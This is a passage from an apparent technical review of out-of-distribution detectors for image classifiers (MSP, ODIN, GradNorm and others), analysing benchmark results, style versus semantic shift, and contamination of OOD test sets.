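A smaller network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks, even though dogs and trucks aren't close in meaning. In this example, the failure depends on whether the new object shares the few features that the network uses, and similarity of meaning is only one reason why it might.

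For ImageNet, Li and colleagues measured how much information the features contain for separating ID from OOD images. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both kinds of image and tested it on held-out ones. A real detector can't be trained this way because it has no examples from the OOD set. Even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, which Yang and colleagues built from ImageNet-21K. With features from a very large DINOv2 model pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than five points below perfect.

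The features also contain information that detectors fail to use. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a given OOD set, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and plants, so choosing which directions to keep requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like.

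Missing information should hurt all scores that use the same features, so it can't explain why GradNorm trails MSP. Irrelevant features might explain it, because GradNorm's feature norm adds up every activation with equal weight, and a difference in a few of them can have little effect on the sum. MSP depends on logits, which weight the features by their relevance to each class. Li and colleagues didn't test GradNorm or ODIN, so this explanation is a conjecture.

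The weighting can also remove useful information. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that small weights in the last layer suppress features that would help tell known classes from unknown ones. Their detector improved when it used the features from both before and after weighting. If this loss were the main problem on near images, we would expect GradNorm to outperform MSP, because GradNorm's feature norm uses the activations before the last layer. It does not outperform MSP in the near results.

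The argument of Li and colleagues may also not apply to every detector. A linear oracle doesn't set a strict limit, since a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear one can't. ODIN isn't limited to the last layer's features either, because its gradients with respect to the pixels depend on every layer of the network. One of their examples is doubtful too. They report that logit-based scores perform at about chance on the "striped" class of Textures, and present this as confident error. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the striped pictures often show zebras, an ImageNet class, so some of that confidence is justified.

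Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, studied whether responses to perturbation contain extra information. Unlike ODIN, which perturbs the input, this method switches off a transformer's attention heads. It uses 77 numbers per input to record how the network's output features react. In 19 settings across seven datasets, a linear classifier given OOD labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 87% to 100%. Detectors without such labels did worse, and the perturbation detector did not meaningfully improve on plain Mahalanobis distance.

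The gap was especially large for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the classifier with labels reached 88.2% and the detectors without them scored between 51% and 60%. The responses contained a usable signal, but the detectors couldn't use it without examples of the new class. If pixel perturbations behave the same way, ODIN's extra information may help little on near-distribution images.

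Balachandran agrees with Li and colleagues about this gap but warns that some apparent failures have a simpler cause. In a test on scanned documents, the perturbation detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, on memos labeled OOD. But memos were one of the network's training classes and were also in the detector's reference data. After Balachandran removed them from both and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

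## Do the detectors respond to image style more than to new classes?

Covariate shift offers a simple explanation for why ODIN and GradNorm beat MSP on far images but lose to it on near ones. A detector that reacts to style has an advantage on far sets, but not on near sets whose pictures look like ImageNet's. Semantic similarity doesn't explain the pattern well.

In an extreme case, style alone is enough to detect OOD images. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a score meant to detect covariate shift using only statistics from a network's early layers. On a classic benchmark built around MNIST, this score beat all earlier detectors and separated ID from OOD images almost perfectly. The ImageNet far sets are less crude than that benchmark, so style may contribute much less to the results there.

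### Photographs and sketches

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, separated the two kinds of shift with DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same classes in several styles. They split the classes into groups A and B and used only photographs of group A as ID. This left three kinds of OOD image:

| | Group A (known classes) | Group B (new classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | ID | semantic shift |
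| Sketches | covariate shift | both shifts |

According to *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021), photographs of new classes were the hardest to detect, followed by sketches of known classes. Sketches of new classes, which differed in both style and class, were the easiest. A change of style was thus easier to detect than a new class.

The style explanation predicts this result if we treat photographs of new classes as a near set and sketches of new classes as a far set. However, a sketch differs from a photograph much more than a photograph of a plant differs from ImageNet's photographs. The experiment shows that a large change of style helps detection, but it doesn't show how much the milder differences in OpenOOD's far group help.

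### New classes from ImageNet's own source

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to test new classes with as little covariate shift as possible. All its images come from ImageNet-21K, whose creators collected them in the same way as those of ImageNet-1K. Most of the work went into avoiding overlap with the known classes:

1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and every class above or below one of them in the WordNet tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes ice cream.
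2. They removed everything under "organism", because the tree handles living things inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not above "cattle" in the tree. This left 5,074 classes.
3. They kept the classes that share a direct parent with an ImageNet-1K class, as a coffee maker does with a microwave. This left 2,874.
4. They compared 13,831 pairs of neighboring classes by eye and dropped those that people can't tell apart, such as violas and violins.

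They also excluded classes that a network might reasonably treat as known. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so it is unclear whether a cat is new to it. The selection took 20 hours, and a final check for mislabeled images took another six. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It contains no animals or plants, so it can't be used to test cases like the fur seal.

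Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, using OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD as OOD sets. These are average AUROCs in percent for five of the detectors, with each one's lead over MSP in percentage points. ASH-B is a variant of ASH.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | Lead | ImageNet-OOD | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | – | 79.8 | – |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | +3.3 | 80.5 | +0.7 |
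| Energy score | 87.6 | +3.0 | 79.9 | +0.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | +4.3 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | +5.5 | 79.5 | −0.3 |

The detectors' leads over MSP almost disappear on ImageNet-OOD. None of the nine beats MSP by even one point, and KNN falls 20 points behind.

Neither ODIN nor GradNorm was among the nine, but Yang and colleagues tested both separately on a single ResNet-50:

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
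|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| ODIN, T = 1,000, ε = 0.0014 | 86.5 | 80.1 |
| ODIN, T = 1,000, no pixel step | 87.4 | 80.4 |
| GradNorm | 80.4 | 73.8 |

ODIN's lead over MSP shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.9, much like the leads of the other detectors. Both ODIN rows use the same temperature, so the difference between them shows the effect of the pixel step. The step lowers AUROC by 0.9 points on OpenImage-O, the far set, and by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, the near set, so ODIN's advantage over MSP on these two sets comes entirely from the temperature.

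GradNorm trails MSP on both datasets, by 3.6 points on OpenImage-O and 5.4 on ImageNet-OOD. In OpenOOD, the two tied on OpenImage-O, also with a ResNet-50, so details such as the exact weights or the implementation seem to shift the gap by several points.

Even the small lead that remains on ImageNet-OOD may have little to do with new classes. Yang and colleagues split the ID photographs into those the classifier labels correctly and those it misclassifies. The maximum logit was slightly worse than MSP at separating the correctly labeled photographs from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of 86.3% against 86.9%. It was better only with the misclassified ones, at 61.8% against 54.7%. ODIN without the pixel step ranks images in almost the same order as the maximum logit, so its small lead probably also comes from the misclassified photographs.

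Later results with CLIP also show small leads. Liang, Hou and colleagues report an AUROC of 80.27% on ImageNet-OOD for a version of LogitGap, compared with 78.33% for CLIP's equivalent of MSP. This version of LogitGap uses a small set of ID images to choose how many logits to include.

The shrinking leads fit both the style explanation and the similarity explanation. Every class in ImageNet-OOD is a sibling of a known class in the WordNet tree, whereas OpenImage-O is a broad mix. Yang and colleagues therefore brought the new classes closer in meaning to the known ones while also reducing the difference in style.

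### Renditions of known classes

A more direct test uses known classes in unfamiliar styles. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, origami, tattoos and plush toys. Yang and colleagues compared it with ImageNet-OOD at matched visual distances. They measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet-1K photograph, using features from a network trained without labels on a different photograph collection. They divided each set into 100 groups of images at similar distances and computed a detector's AUROC for each group against ordinary ImageNet photographs.

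Images further from ImageNet were easier to detect in both sets. But at similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct (a detector that caps unusually large activations) detected the renditions of known classes more easily than the photographs of new classes. To measure the difference, Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set:

AUROC = α + β · distance

For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for α was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals also didn't overlap for ViM and ReAct, but they did for MSP. Because α is the predicted AUROC at zero distance, the gap at realistic distances could be larger or smaller than the difference in α if the two lines have different slopes.

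The table gives the percentage of correctly classified familiar images that each detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Maximum logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy score | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
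| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |

The four detectors reject ordinary photographs at similar rates. On corrupted photographs and renditions, MSP rejects about half of the images that the classifier labeled correctly, and the other three detectors reject 12 to 32 percentage points more. The classifier's mistakes can't explain these rejections, because it made none on these images.

A single photograph of an ostrich shows the same effect. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognized it with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked the image above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. The energy score had ranked the original image above 99% of ImageNet-OOD, but it ranked the zoomed image above only 83.7%. ViM ranked the zoomed image above 61.6%.

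Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so every AUROC should be close to 50%. On five random ResNet-50s, the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was about 50%. But the detectors scored severely blurred photographs as more OOD than ordinary photographs, and severely noisy photographs and renditions as less OOD.

The scores can therefore react to low-level image properties unrelated to learned classes. But this can't be why the detectors reject renditions when applied to trained networks, because the effect goes in the opposite direction. The detectors score ImageNet-R as more in-distribution than ordinary photographs on the random networks and less in-distribution on the trained ones.

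### ODIN against MSP on each kind of shift

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested ODIN separately on changes of style and on new classes in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They counted renditions and corrupted photographs of known classes as OOD, so a high AUROC on these sets means the detector flags changes of style. For new classes, they used the easy and hard splits of SSB, which differ in their distance from ImageNet in the WordNet tree. The AUROCs below are averages over five runs with a ResNet-50.

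| OOD images | Shift | MSP | Maximum logit | ODIN | ODIN minus MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | covariate | 80.53 | 86.71 | 85.62 | +5.09 |
| ImageNet-C | covariate | 64.63 | 67.92 | 63.69 | −0.94 |
| SSB-easy | semantic | 80.16 | 80.28 | 74.56 | −5.60 |
| SSB-hard | semantic | 75.01 | 75.05 | 75.27 | +0.26 |

MSP detects renditions of known classes and photographs of distant new classes about equally well. ODIN detects the renditions better than the photographs, by 11 points. In this table, ODIN clearly outperforms MSP only when the style changes, which fits the explanation well.

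The two SSB rows are evidence against the similarity explanation. If closeness in meaning were the main reason for ODIN's errors, ODIN should do better on the easy split than on the hard one, as MSP and the maximum logit do by about five points, but it does slightly worse. Closeness did matter for ODIN in the same study on a set of bird species, where Wang and colleagues used visual attributes to choose the easy and hard classes. ODIN's AUROC fell from 86.24% on the easy birds to 73.88% on the hard ones, while MSP's fell less, from 88.11% to 79.43%. Tree distance may be a poor measure of the similarity that affects ODIN.

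Other parts of the table weaken the case that ODIN is a style detector. It has no advantage on corrupted photographs. On renditions the maximum logit does even better, so detecting them doesn't require ODIN's pixel step. The result also depends on how the network was trained. When Wang and colleagues used a training loss designed for recognizing unknown classes, ODIN fell behind MSP on ImageNet-R as well, at 77.03% against 78.68%. But it again did worse on the easy split of SSB (68.72%) than on the hard one (71.23%).

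The CIFAR-10 results are mixed too. On LSUN-R, a set of scenes with obvious resizing artifacts, ODIN scores 96.16% and MSP 94.88%. In the CIFAR+10 test, the classifier learns four CIFAR-10 classes, and the OOD images come from ten CIFAR-100 classes. The two datasets differ little in style, and ODIN scores 81.37%, well below MSP's 93.81%.

Other results from the same study don't fit the apparent contrast between these two. ODIN trails MSP by 7.6 points on Textures, whose images look nothing like those in CIFAR-10, but leads by 1.1 points on held-out classes of TinyImageNet, which share the style of the training classes.

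Wang and colleagues also tested GradNorm on CIFAR-10 networks trained with outlier exposure. It beat MSP on all six OOD sets from other sources, but always by less than a point. On three tests with new classes from the CIFAR family, the two methods were within 0.3 points of each other. On held-out TinyImageNet classes, GradNorm reached 60.56%, compared with 78.67% for MSP. These results fit the style explanation, but GradNorm's leads are tiny and its large loss comes from a single test set.

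### Where style enters the network

To see how the two shifts affect a network internally, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation after each of its four blocks. For the other six CIFAR-10 classes, activations in the early blocks were similar to those for the training classes, and differences appeared only in later blocks. For house numbers, activations differed greatly in the early blocks, presumably because the low-level image statistics differ. In later blocks, the activations for some image sets with such large early differences became more like those for the training classes.

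A detector that uses only the last layer can therefore miss a change of style that is obvious in the early layers. GradNorm uses only the last layer, which may partly explain why it performed barely above chance on house numbers in OpenOOD. ODIN's pixel gradient also reflects the early blocks, but the step that uses it lowered AUROC on both sets in the ResNet-50 test of Yang and colleagues.

### When restyled images count as familiar

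If GradNorm and ODIN owe their far results to style, they should suffer badly in a test that requires them to accept known classes in new styles. Zhang and colleagues ran such a full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5. They left the OOD sets unchanged and added three kinds of picture to the ID images:

- 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over 15 types of corruption and five levels of severity
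- the renditions in ImageNet-R
- ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same classes

The table compares standard and full-spectrum AUROCs. The full-spectrum results for ImageNet-200 come from *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), and all the others come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Detector | Near, standard | Near, full | Far, standard | Far, full |
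|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| ImageNet-1K | GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |
| ImageNet-200 | MSP | 83.34 | 54.35 | 90.13 | 66.11 |
| ImageNet-200 | ODIN | 80.27 | 48.33 | 91.71 | 66.25 |

GradNorm's results are the opposite of what the style explanation predicts. On ImageNet-1K, it loses 10.3 points on the near group and 6.8 on the far group, while MSP loses 15.2 and 12.9. GradNorm therefore overtakes MSP on the near group, and its lead on the far group grows from 5 points to 11.

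Part of the reason may be that MSP tends to give misclassified images low scores. The classifier labels 76% of the ordinary ID photographs correctly, but only 54% of the enlarged ID set. The misclassified images still count as ID in the full-spectrum test, so their low scores worsen MSP's result.

GradNorm's score is much less sensitive to classification errors than MSP's. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified ID photographs as OOD, MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose from 79.2% to 86.8%, while GradNorm's fell from 73.8% to 72.2%. GradNorm's smaller loss in the full-spectrum test may therefore come as much from being less sensitive to errors as from being less sensitive to unfamiliar styles. Even so, its far AUROC should not have stayed at 83% if its success on plants and textures depended mainly on flagging unfamiliar styles.

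ODIN's results fit the prediction only weakly. On ImageNet-200 it loses about three points more than MSP on the near group and 1.4 more on the far group, where its lead over MSP nearly disappears. The standard and full-spectrum figures come from different teams, so differences of this size could also reflect their networks or settings. ODIN's near AUROC of 48.33% means it scores new classes as slightly more familiar than the mixture of ordinary and restyled ID images.

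Performance drops much more for both detectors on ImageNet-200 than for MSP and GradNorm on ImageNet-1K, probably because renditions make up most of the ID images in ImageNet-200. The two benchmarks use the same 30,000 renditions, but ImageNet-200 has only about a fifth as many ordinary ID photographs.

One set of full-spectrum results suggests that GradNorm's success on far-distribution data depends on low-level properties of images. Zhang and colleagues tested six ways of altering the training images, such as changing their style or mixing them with other pictures, which should make a network less dependent on such properties. All six lowered GradNorm's far AUROC, by 2 to 13 points, while five raised MSP's. With PixMix, which blends pairs of images, GradNorm went from 11 points above MSP to 3.5 points below it.

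The training may instead have changed the size of the features, which GradNorm uses directly. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-10 with Mixup, another method that blends training images. On datasets from other sources, Mixup lowered the energy score's average AUROC from 94.5% to 83.5%, while MSP's fell less, from 93.4% to 87.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to smaller maximum outputs when training divides confidence between two classes.

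### Varying meaning and style separately

The experiments so far mostly compare whole datasets, which differ in many ways at once. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead measured both shifts for each image and tested ODIN and GradNorm at every combination of the two. Their method relies on the fact that CLIP places texts and images in the same feature space:

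1. They wrote short texts that combine a class with a style, such as a blurry photo of a dog, and changed either the class or the style.
2. From these texts they learned a transformation of CLIP's features. The first half of the transformed features responds mainly to the class, and the second half mainly to the style.
3. They applied the same transformation to images. The semantic shift of a test image is its distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image in the first half, and its covariate shift is the corresponding distance in the second half.
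4. They sorted the images of ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each shift, which gives 64 combinations, and ran the detectors on a ResNet-50.

The table shows how many points a detector's AUROC gains or loses with each additional level.

| Detector | Per level of semantic shift | Per level of covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 |
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 |
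| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 |

This study provides the best evidence against the style explanation for ODIN. ODIN's AUROC rises with semantic shift almost as steeply as MSP's, and it reacts least to covariate shift of the eight detectors tested. More covariate shift also makes detection slightly harder for all five detectors in the table. Long and colleagues suggest that an unusual style interferes with the features the network uses to recognize objects.

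The semantic effect may be somewhat exaggerated. Long and colleagues deliberately kept images that are hard to classify as ID or OOD, such as a picture labeled "athlete" that shows a T-shirt, which is an ImageNet class. Such images probably belong mostly to the lowest semantic levels, where accepting them as ID lowers a detector's AUROC even though they contain an ID object.

GradNorm behaves differently from the other detectors. Its AUROC rises by about 9 points from the lowest to the highest semantic level, compared with 39 for MSP. Yet in OpenOOD, GradNorm gains 17 points from the near group to the far group and MSP only 9. Distance in meaning or style, as CLIP measures them, doesn't seem to explain why GradNorm detects plants and textures easily. Long and colleagues suspect that the cause is low-level features CLIP does not capture. A broader style explanation could therefore still be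 right for GradNorm, with fine visual detail mattering more than recognizable styles such as sketches.

ImageNet-21K has few strong changes of style, so Long and colleagues used a text-to-image model to generate images in styles ranging from realistic photographs to paper cutouts. On these images, by contrast, many detectors improved as the covariate shift grew. Apparently, a mild change of style makes a new class harder to recognize as new, but a drastic change is enough on its own to make a detector flag the image. This would reconcile the results with those on ImageNet-R, which contains drastically different styles such as cartoons and tattoos.

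The results on generated images also suggest that style labels don't capture every kind of shift. At low levels of semantic shift, most detectors did better on generated images than on real photographs. Long and colleagues attribute this to differences that remain between generated and real images even when the subject and style match. Photographs from different websites may differ in similarly subtle ways, and ODIN and GradNorm could react to those differences even though they respond weakly to measured style.

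## How much comes from flawed test sets and tuning?

Some images that benchmarks label OOD show an ImageNet object, so a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. If near sets contain many of these images, detectors will score badly on those sets even if they recognize new classes well. How researchers picked or processed the OOD images, and which images they used to tune the detectors, could also distort the comparison with MSP.

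### ImageNet objects in the OOD sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of eleven OOD sets in common use. They ignored the images they couldn't judge, at most 6.7% of a sample, and counted how many of the rest showed an object from one of ImageNet-1K's classes. These are the rates for eight of the sets:

| OOD set | Use | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near group, OpenOOD v1.5 | 41.6% |
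| Textures | far group, v1.5 | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | far group, v1.5 | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | far group, v1.5 | 2.5% |
| Species | near group, version 1 | 57.0% |
| ImageNet-O | near group, version 1 | 20.2% |
| Places | 2021 GradNorm test | 59.5% |
| SSB-easy | tests of semantic distance | 53.4% |

NINCO should contain no such images, because its makers checked every picture. The near group in OpenOOD v1.5 therefore combines a clean set with a heavily contaminated one.

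Contamination is categorical when a class in the OOD set is the same as an ImageNet class or a kind of it. For example, Places includes hayfields and cornfields, and "hay" and "corn" are ImageNet classes. Many of the fungi in Species are mushrooms, another ImageNet class. Contamination is incidental when the class is new but a particular picture also shows an object from an ImageNet class. A photograph of the sky may contain a plane, for example, and a photograph of a table knife may also show a plate.

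Removing overlapping classes from a test set can still leave ID objects in the remaining images. Four of the 47 patterns in Textures match ImageNet classes: bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled. In a version of Textures without those four, 20.0% of the images still contain ID objects.

Sets drawn from ImageNet-21K are especially prone to both problems. The survey includes five of them, with rates from 20% to 53%. Their makers mostly relied on class names and the WordNet tree to exclude known classes, but the tree misses some overlaps. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, yet its pictures mostly show German shepherds, an ImageNet class.

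### When the better detector loses points

Contamination most lowers the scores of networks that recognize objects well. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. The bat is not an ImageNet-1K class, but "orange" is. A Vision Transformer recognized the oranges with enough confidence for MSP to accept the image, which the test counts as an error. A ResNet-50 missed the oranges and classified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that MSP rejected the image, which the test counts as a success.

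Removing the images that contain ID objects from the test sets lowered FPR95 for both MSP and the Mahalanobis detector on a Vision Transformer. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for Mahalanobis. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. More than 85% of the Species images that a strong detector had supposedly accepted in error did contain ID objects.

Contamination made Mahalanobis look about seven points worse relative to MSP than it was. An error that large could easily matter for GradNorm and ODIN, which trail MSP on the near group by only 3.1 and 1.3 AUROC points.

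### A ceiling on AUROC

For AUROC, the effect of contamination follows from a simple formula. Take one OOD image and find the share of ID images that score higher. AUROC is the average of this share over all OOD images, so it splits exactly into a clean part and a contaminated part. If c is the fraction of contaminated images, then

measured AUROC = (1 − c) · AUROC on clean images + c · AUROC on contaminated images

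Suppose contaminated images score just like ordinary ID photographs. The detector can't tell the two apart, so its AUROC on them is 50%. Even a detector that separates every clean image perfectly then reaches only

0.584 · 100% + 0.416 · 50% = 79.2%

on SSB-hard. The same calculation gives ceilings of 87.2% on Textures, 97.6% on OpenImage-O and 98.8% on the iNaturalist plants, for a far average of about 94.5%.

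Real detectors exceed these ceilings. On ResNet-50, ASH averages 95.74% across the far-distribution test sets, and Yahiaoui and colleagues list 96.53% for SCALE. On Textures, even ODIN (89.00%) and GradNorm (92.05%) exceed the ceiling, so the assumption must be wrong for at least some of the images.

The formula also shows how wrong it is. The last column gives the lowest AUROC each detector can have on the contaminated images, calculated from its measured score by assuming that it separates the clean images perfectly. All figures are percentages.

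| OOD set | Ceiling | Measured AUROC | Detector and network | Minimum on contaminated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 79.2 | 92.7 | ViM, EVA-02 | 82 |
| SSB-easy | 73.3 | 80.3 | maximum logit, ResNet-50 | 63 |
| Textures | 87.2 | 98.0 | ViM, ResNet-50 | 92 |
| ImageNet-O | 89.9 | 92.8 | Mahalanobis, Vision Transformer | 64 |

On Textures, ViM must score the contaminated images below ordinary ID photographs at least 92% of the time. A close-up of a zebra's stripes contains an ImageNet object but looks little like a normal photograph of a zebra. An orange in the background may also barely affect the network's output. Such images are ID by definition, but detectors often score them as OOD.

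The survey's sampling error is too small to change this. With 400 images, the rate for SSB-hard is uncertain by about five points in either direction, which moves the ceiling by only 2.5 points. The SSB-hard result needs some caution because EVA-02's pretraining on ImageNet-21K included that set's classes. The network may have learned to separate "rainbow lorikeet" from "lorikeet" because the two had different labels, even though a rainbow lorikeet is a lorikeet.

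### How much of the near–far drop is contamination?

On ResNet-50, MSP has a measured AUROC of 72.1% on SSB-hard. The AUROC this implies for the clean images depends on MSP's AUROC on the contaminated ones. If MSP gets 50% on the contaminated images, it must get 87.8% on the clean ones, which would make them easier than the average far set. That is hard to believe. If it gets 60%, the implied AUROC on the clean images is 80.7%, close to MSP's 80.0% on NINCO. If it gets 70%, the implied figure is 73.6%, so contamination barely lowers the measured AUROC.

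The maximum logit on a ResNet-50 must have an AUROC of at least 63% on the contaminated images in SSB-easy, which is a rough guide to SSB-hard. If MSP does equally well on the contaminated images in SSB-hard, its AUROC on the clean ones is at most 78.6%, and cleaning SSB-hard would raise its near average by at most about three points. Even if the AUROC on the contaminated images were 50%, the gain would be about eight points for each of MSP, ODIN and GradNorm.

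Contamination could explain a large part of MSP's 9.2-point drop from the far group to the near group, but ODIN and GradNorm would still drop by at least seven and nine points, respectively, without it. Cleaning the far sets would also raise the far averages somewhat, so the remaining drops would be larger.

Contamination also affects the evidence on semantic distance. SSB-easy's contamination rate is almost 12 points higher than SSB-hard's, which may be why ODIN did slightly worse on the easy split than on the hard one in the tests by Wang and colleagues. But MSP still did better on the easy split, so contamination would have to hurt ODIN much more than MSP to explain the whole result.

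### Does contamination explain GradNorm's deficit?

Contamination with ID objects can't be the main reason GradNorm and ODIN trail MSP, because both trail by more on NINCO, which has no ID objects, than on SSB-hard. GradNorm is 0.2 points behind MSP on SSB-hard and 5.9 behind on NINCO, while ODIN's deficit grows from 0.4 points to 2.2. If GradNorm trailed because it correctly accepted more ID objects, its deficit should be large on SSB-hard and disappear on NINCO.

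Contamination could instead be hiding part of GradNorm's weakness on SSB-hard. Suppose GradNorm trails MSP by 5.9 points on the clean images there too. These make up 58.4% of the set, so they would contribute 3.5 points to its overall deficit. The measured deficit is only 0.2 points, so GradNorm would have to beat MSP by 7.9 points on the contaminated images. It would do so by wrongly flagging more ID objects as OOD, which the benchmark counts as correct.

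A gap of this size is plausible given what happened with MSP and Mahalanobis, and the results on ImageNet-OOD give it some support. On that carefully screened set, GradNorm trailed MSP by almost as much as on NINCO. But in the same tests by Yang and colleagues, GradNorm also trailed MSP on OpenImage-O, where the two tie in OpenOOD.

The ImageNet-200 results are evidence against the idea that contamination hides GradNorm's deficit on SSB-hard. This benchmark uses the same SSB-hard photographs but counts only 200 classes as ID, so far fewer of the images should be contaminated. If the idea were right, GradNorm's deficits on SSB-hard and NINCO should be much closer than they are on ImageNet-1K. They are 8.3 and 12.9 points, a difference of 4.6, compared with 5.7 on ImageNet-1K. Most of the difference remains, so it probably comes from the kinds of image in the two sets. This is only a rough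 check, because ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K also use different networks.

Bitterwolf and colleagues released the 2,715 clean images from their survey, including those from SSB-hard. Running GradNorm and MSP on those images would directly measure the effect of contamination. For the detectors they tested, results varied between the cleaned sets, but the overall conclusions resembled those on NINCO.

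### A test set chosen to fool ResNet-50

ImageNet-O has a different flaw. Its makers kept images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which made GradNorm and ODIN look better than MSP on the near group of OpenOOD's first version. The table gives Lafon and colleagues' AUROC results on this set, in percent, for another ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet-1K, and for a Vision Transformer.

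| Detector | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 28.7 | 81.9 |
| ODIN | 41.5 | 89.9 |
| Energy score | 42.0 | 90.5 |
| GradNorm | 48.2 | not listed |
| Mahalanobis | 74.3 | 92.8 |
| KNN | 75.4 | 88.4 |

On the ResNet-50, MSP gives a random OOD image a higher score than a random ID photograph 71% of the time, which is far worse than guessing, and at the usual threshold it accepts nearly every OOD image. ODIN and the energy score use the same logits, so they also do worse than guessing. KNN and Mahalanobis do much better. They measure distances between feature vectors, which the selection didn't target directly.

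The Vision Transformer is a better network in general, but that explains only a small part of the change. Switching to it raises MSP's AUROC by 7.5 points on OpenImage-O, from 85.0% to 92.5%, but by 53 points on ImageNet-O. The ranking of the detectors also changes. KNN beats the energy score by 33 points on the ResNet-50 but trails it by two points on the transformer. The ImageNet-O images are hard mainly for networks that make the same mistakes as the one used to select them.

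ImageNet-O is also contaminated, but that can't account for MSP's score. Even if every contaminated image scored above every ID photograph, MSP's AUROC on the clean images would be only 36%.

Leaving out ImageNet-O greatly reduces GradNorm's and ODIN's leads over MSP in the 2022 comparison. In version 1, GradNorm's average on the near-distribution sets was 6.4 points above MSP's, and ODIN's was 3.8 points above. Over the remaining three sets, the averages are 84.9% for GradNorm, 83.7% for ODIN and 82.9% for MSP, so GradNorm leads by two points and ODIN by less than one.

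GradNorm's remaining lead comes almost entirely from the iNaturalist plants, where it beat MSP by 5.4 points. On Species and OpenImage-O, the two were within half a point of each other. Version 1.5 of the benchmark places the plants in the far group, so its results for GradNorm are largely consistent with those of the earlier version. GradNorm's apparent success on near images in 2022 came from the plants and from a set chosen to make confidence scores fail.

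"ODIN" can also mean different things in different papers. In the transformer column, its AUROC and FPR95 are identical to the maximum logit's on all four OOD sets that Lafon and colleagues list. We would expect this from a high temperature with the pixel step turned off, so the column probably contains no evidence about perturbations.

### Traces of image processing

Some of ODIN's early tests had a problem that favored detectors. CIFAR classifiers take 32-by-32-pixel images, so Liang and colleagues had to crop or shrink larger pictures to test ODIN on them. Two of the resulting sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, contain shrunken pictures from the LSUN scene collection and from TinyImageNet, respectively. Zhang and colleagues left both sets out of OpenOOD v1.5 because of their artifacts, citing the 2020 paper by Tack and colleagues that introduced the CSI detection method.

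Shrinking an image can leave such traces if the software keeps only one pixel out of every few. This breaks up fine lines and makes edges jagged, whereas averaging neighboring pixels gives a smoother result. If the OOD images have jagged edges and the CIFAR images don't, a detector can separate them by that difference alone, regardless of what the images show.

The artifacts make the task easier for every detector, so they inflate ODIN's absolute scores more clearly than its lead over MSP. When Wang and colleagues tested both on LSUN-R, ODIN led by only about a point.

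ODIN's lead depends heavily on the details of the test, as results on TinyImageNet show. In 2017, ODIN cut FPR95 by 50 points on crops from TinyImageNet. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses TinyImageNet as a near set, ODIN's FPR95 is 55.2%, worse than MSP's 50.7%.

The artifacts can't fully explain this reversal, since the 2017 figures are for crops, not shrunken images. The tests also differ in the network, the training classes and the choice of settings, and a crop may show only part of an object. Still, the comparison gives little reason to think ODIN's early results predict how it performs on near images.

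These artifacts don't affect the ImageNet results, because OpenOOD v1.5 doesn't use either set, but they do affect other research on CIFAR. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 recent papers and found that several still used test data with this kind of problem.

### Tuning on far images

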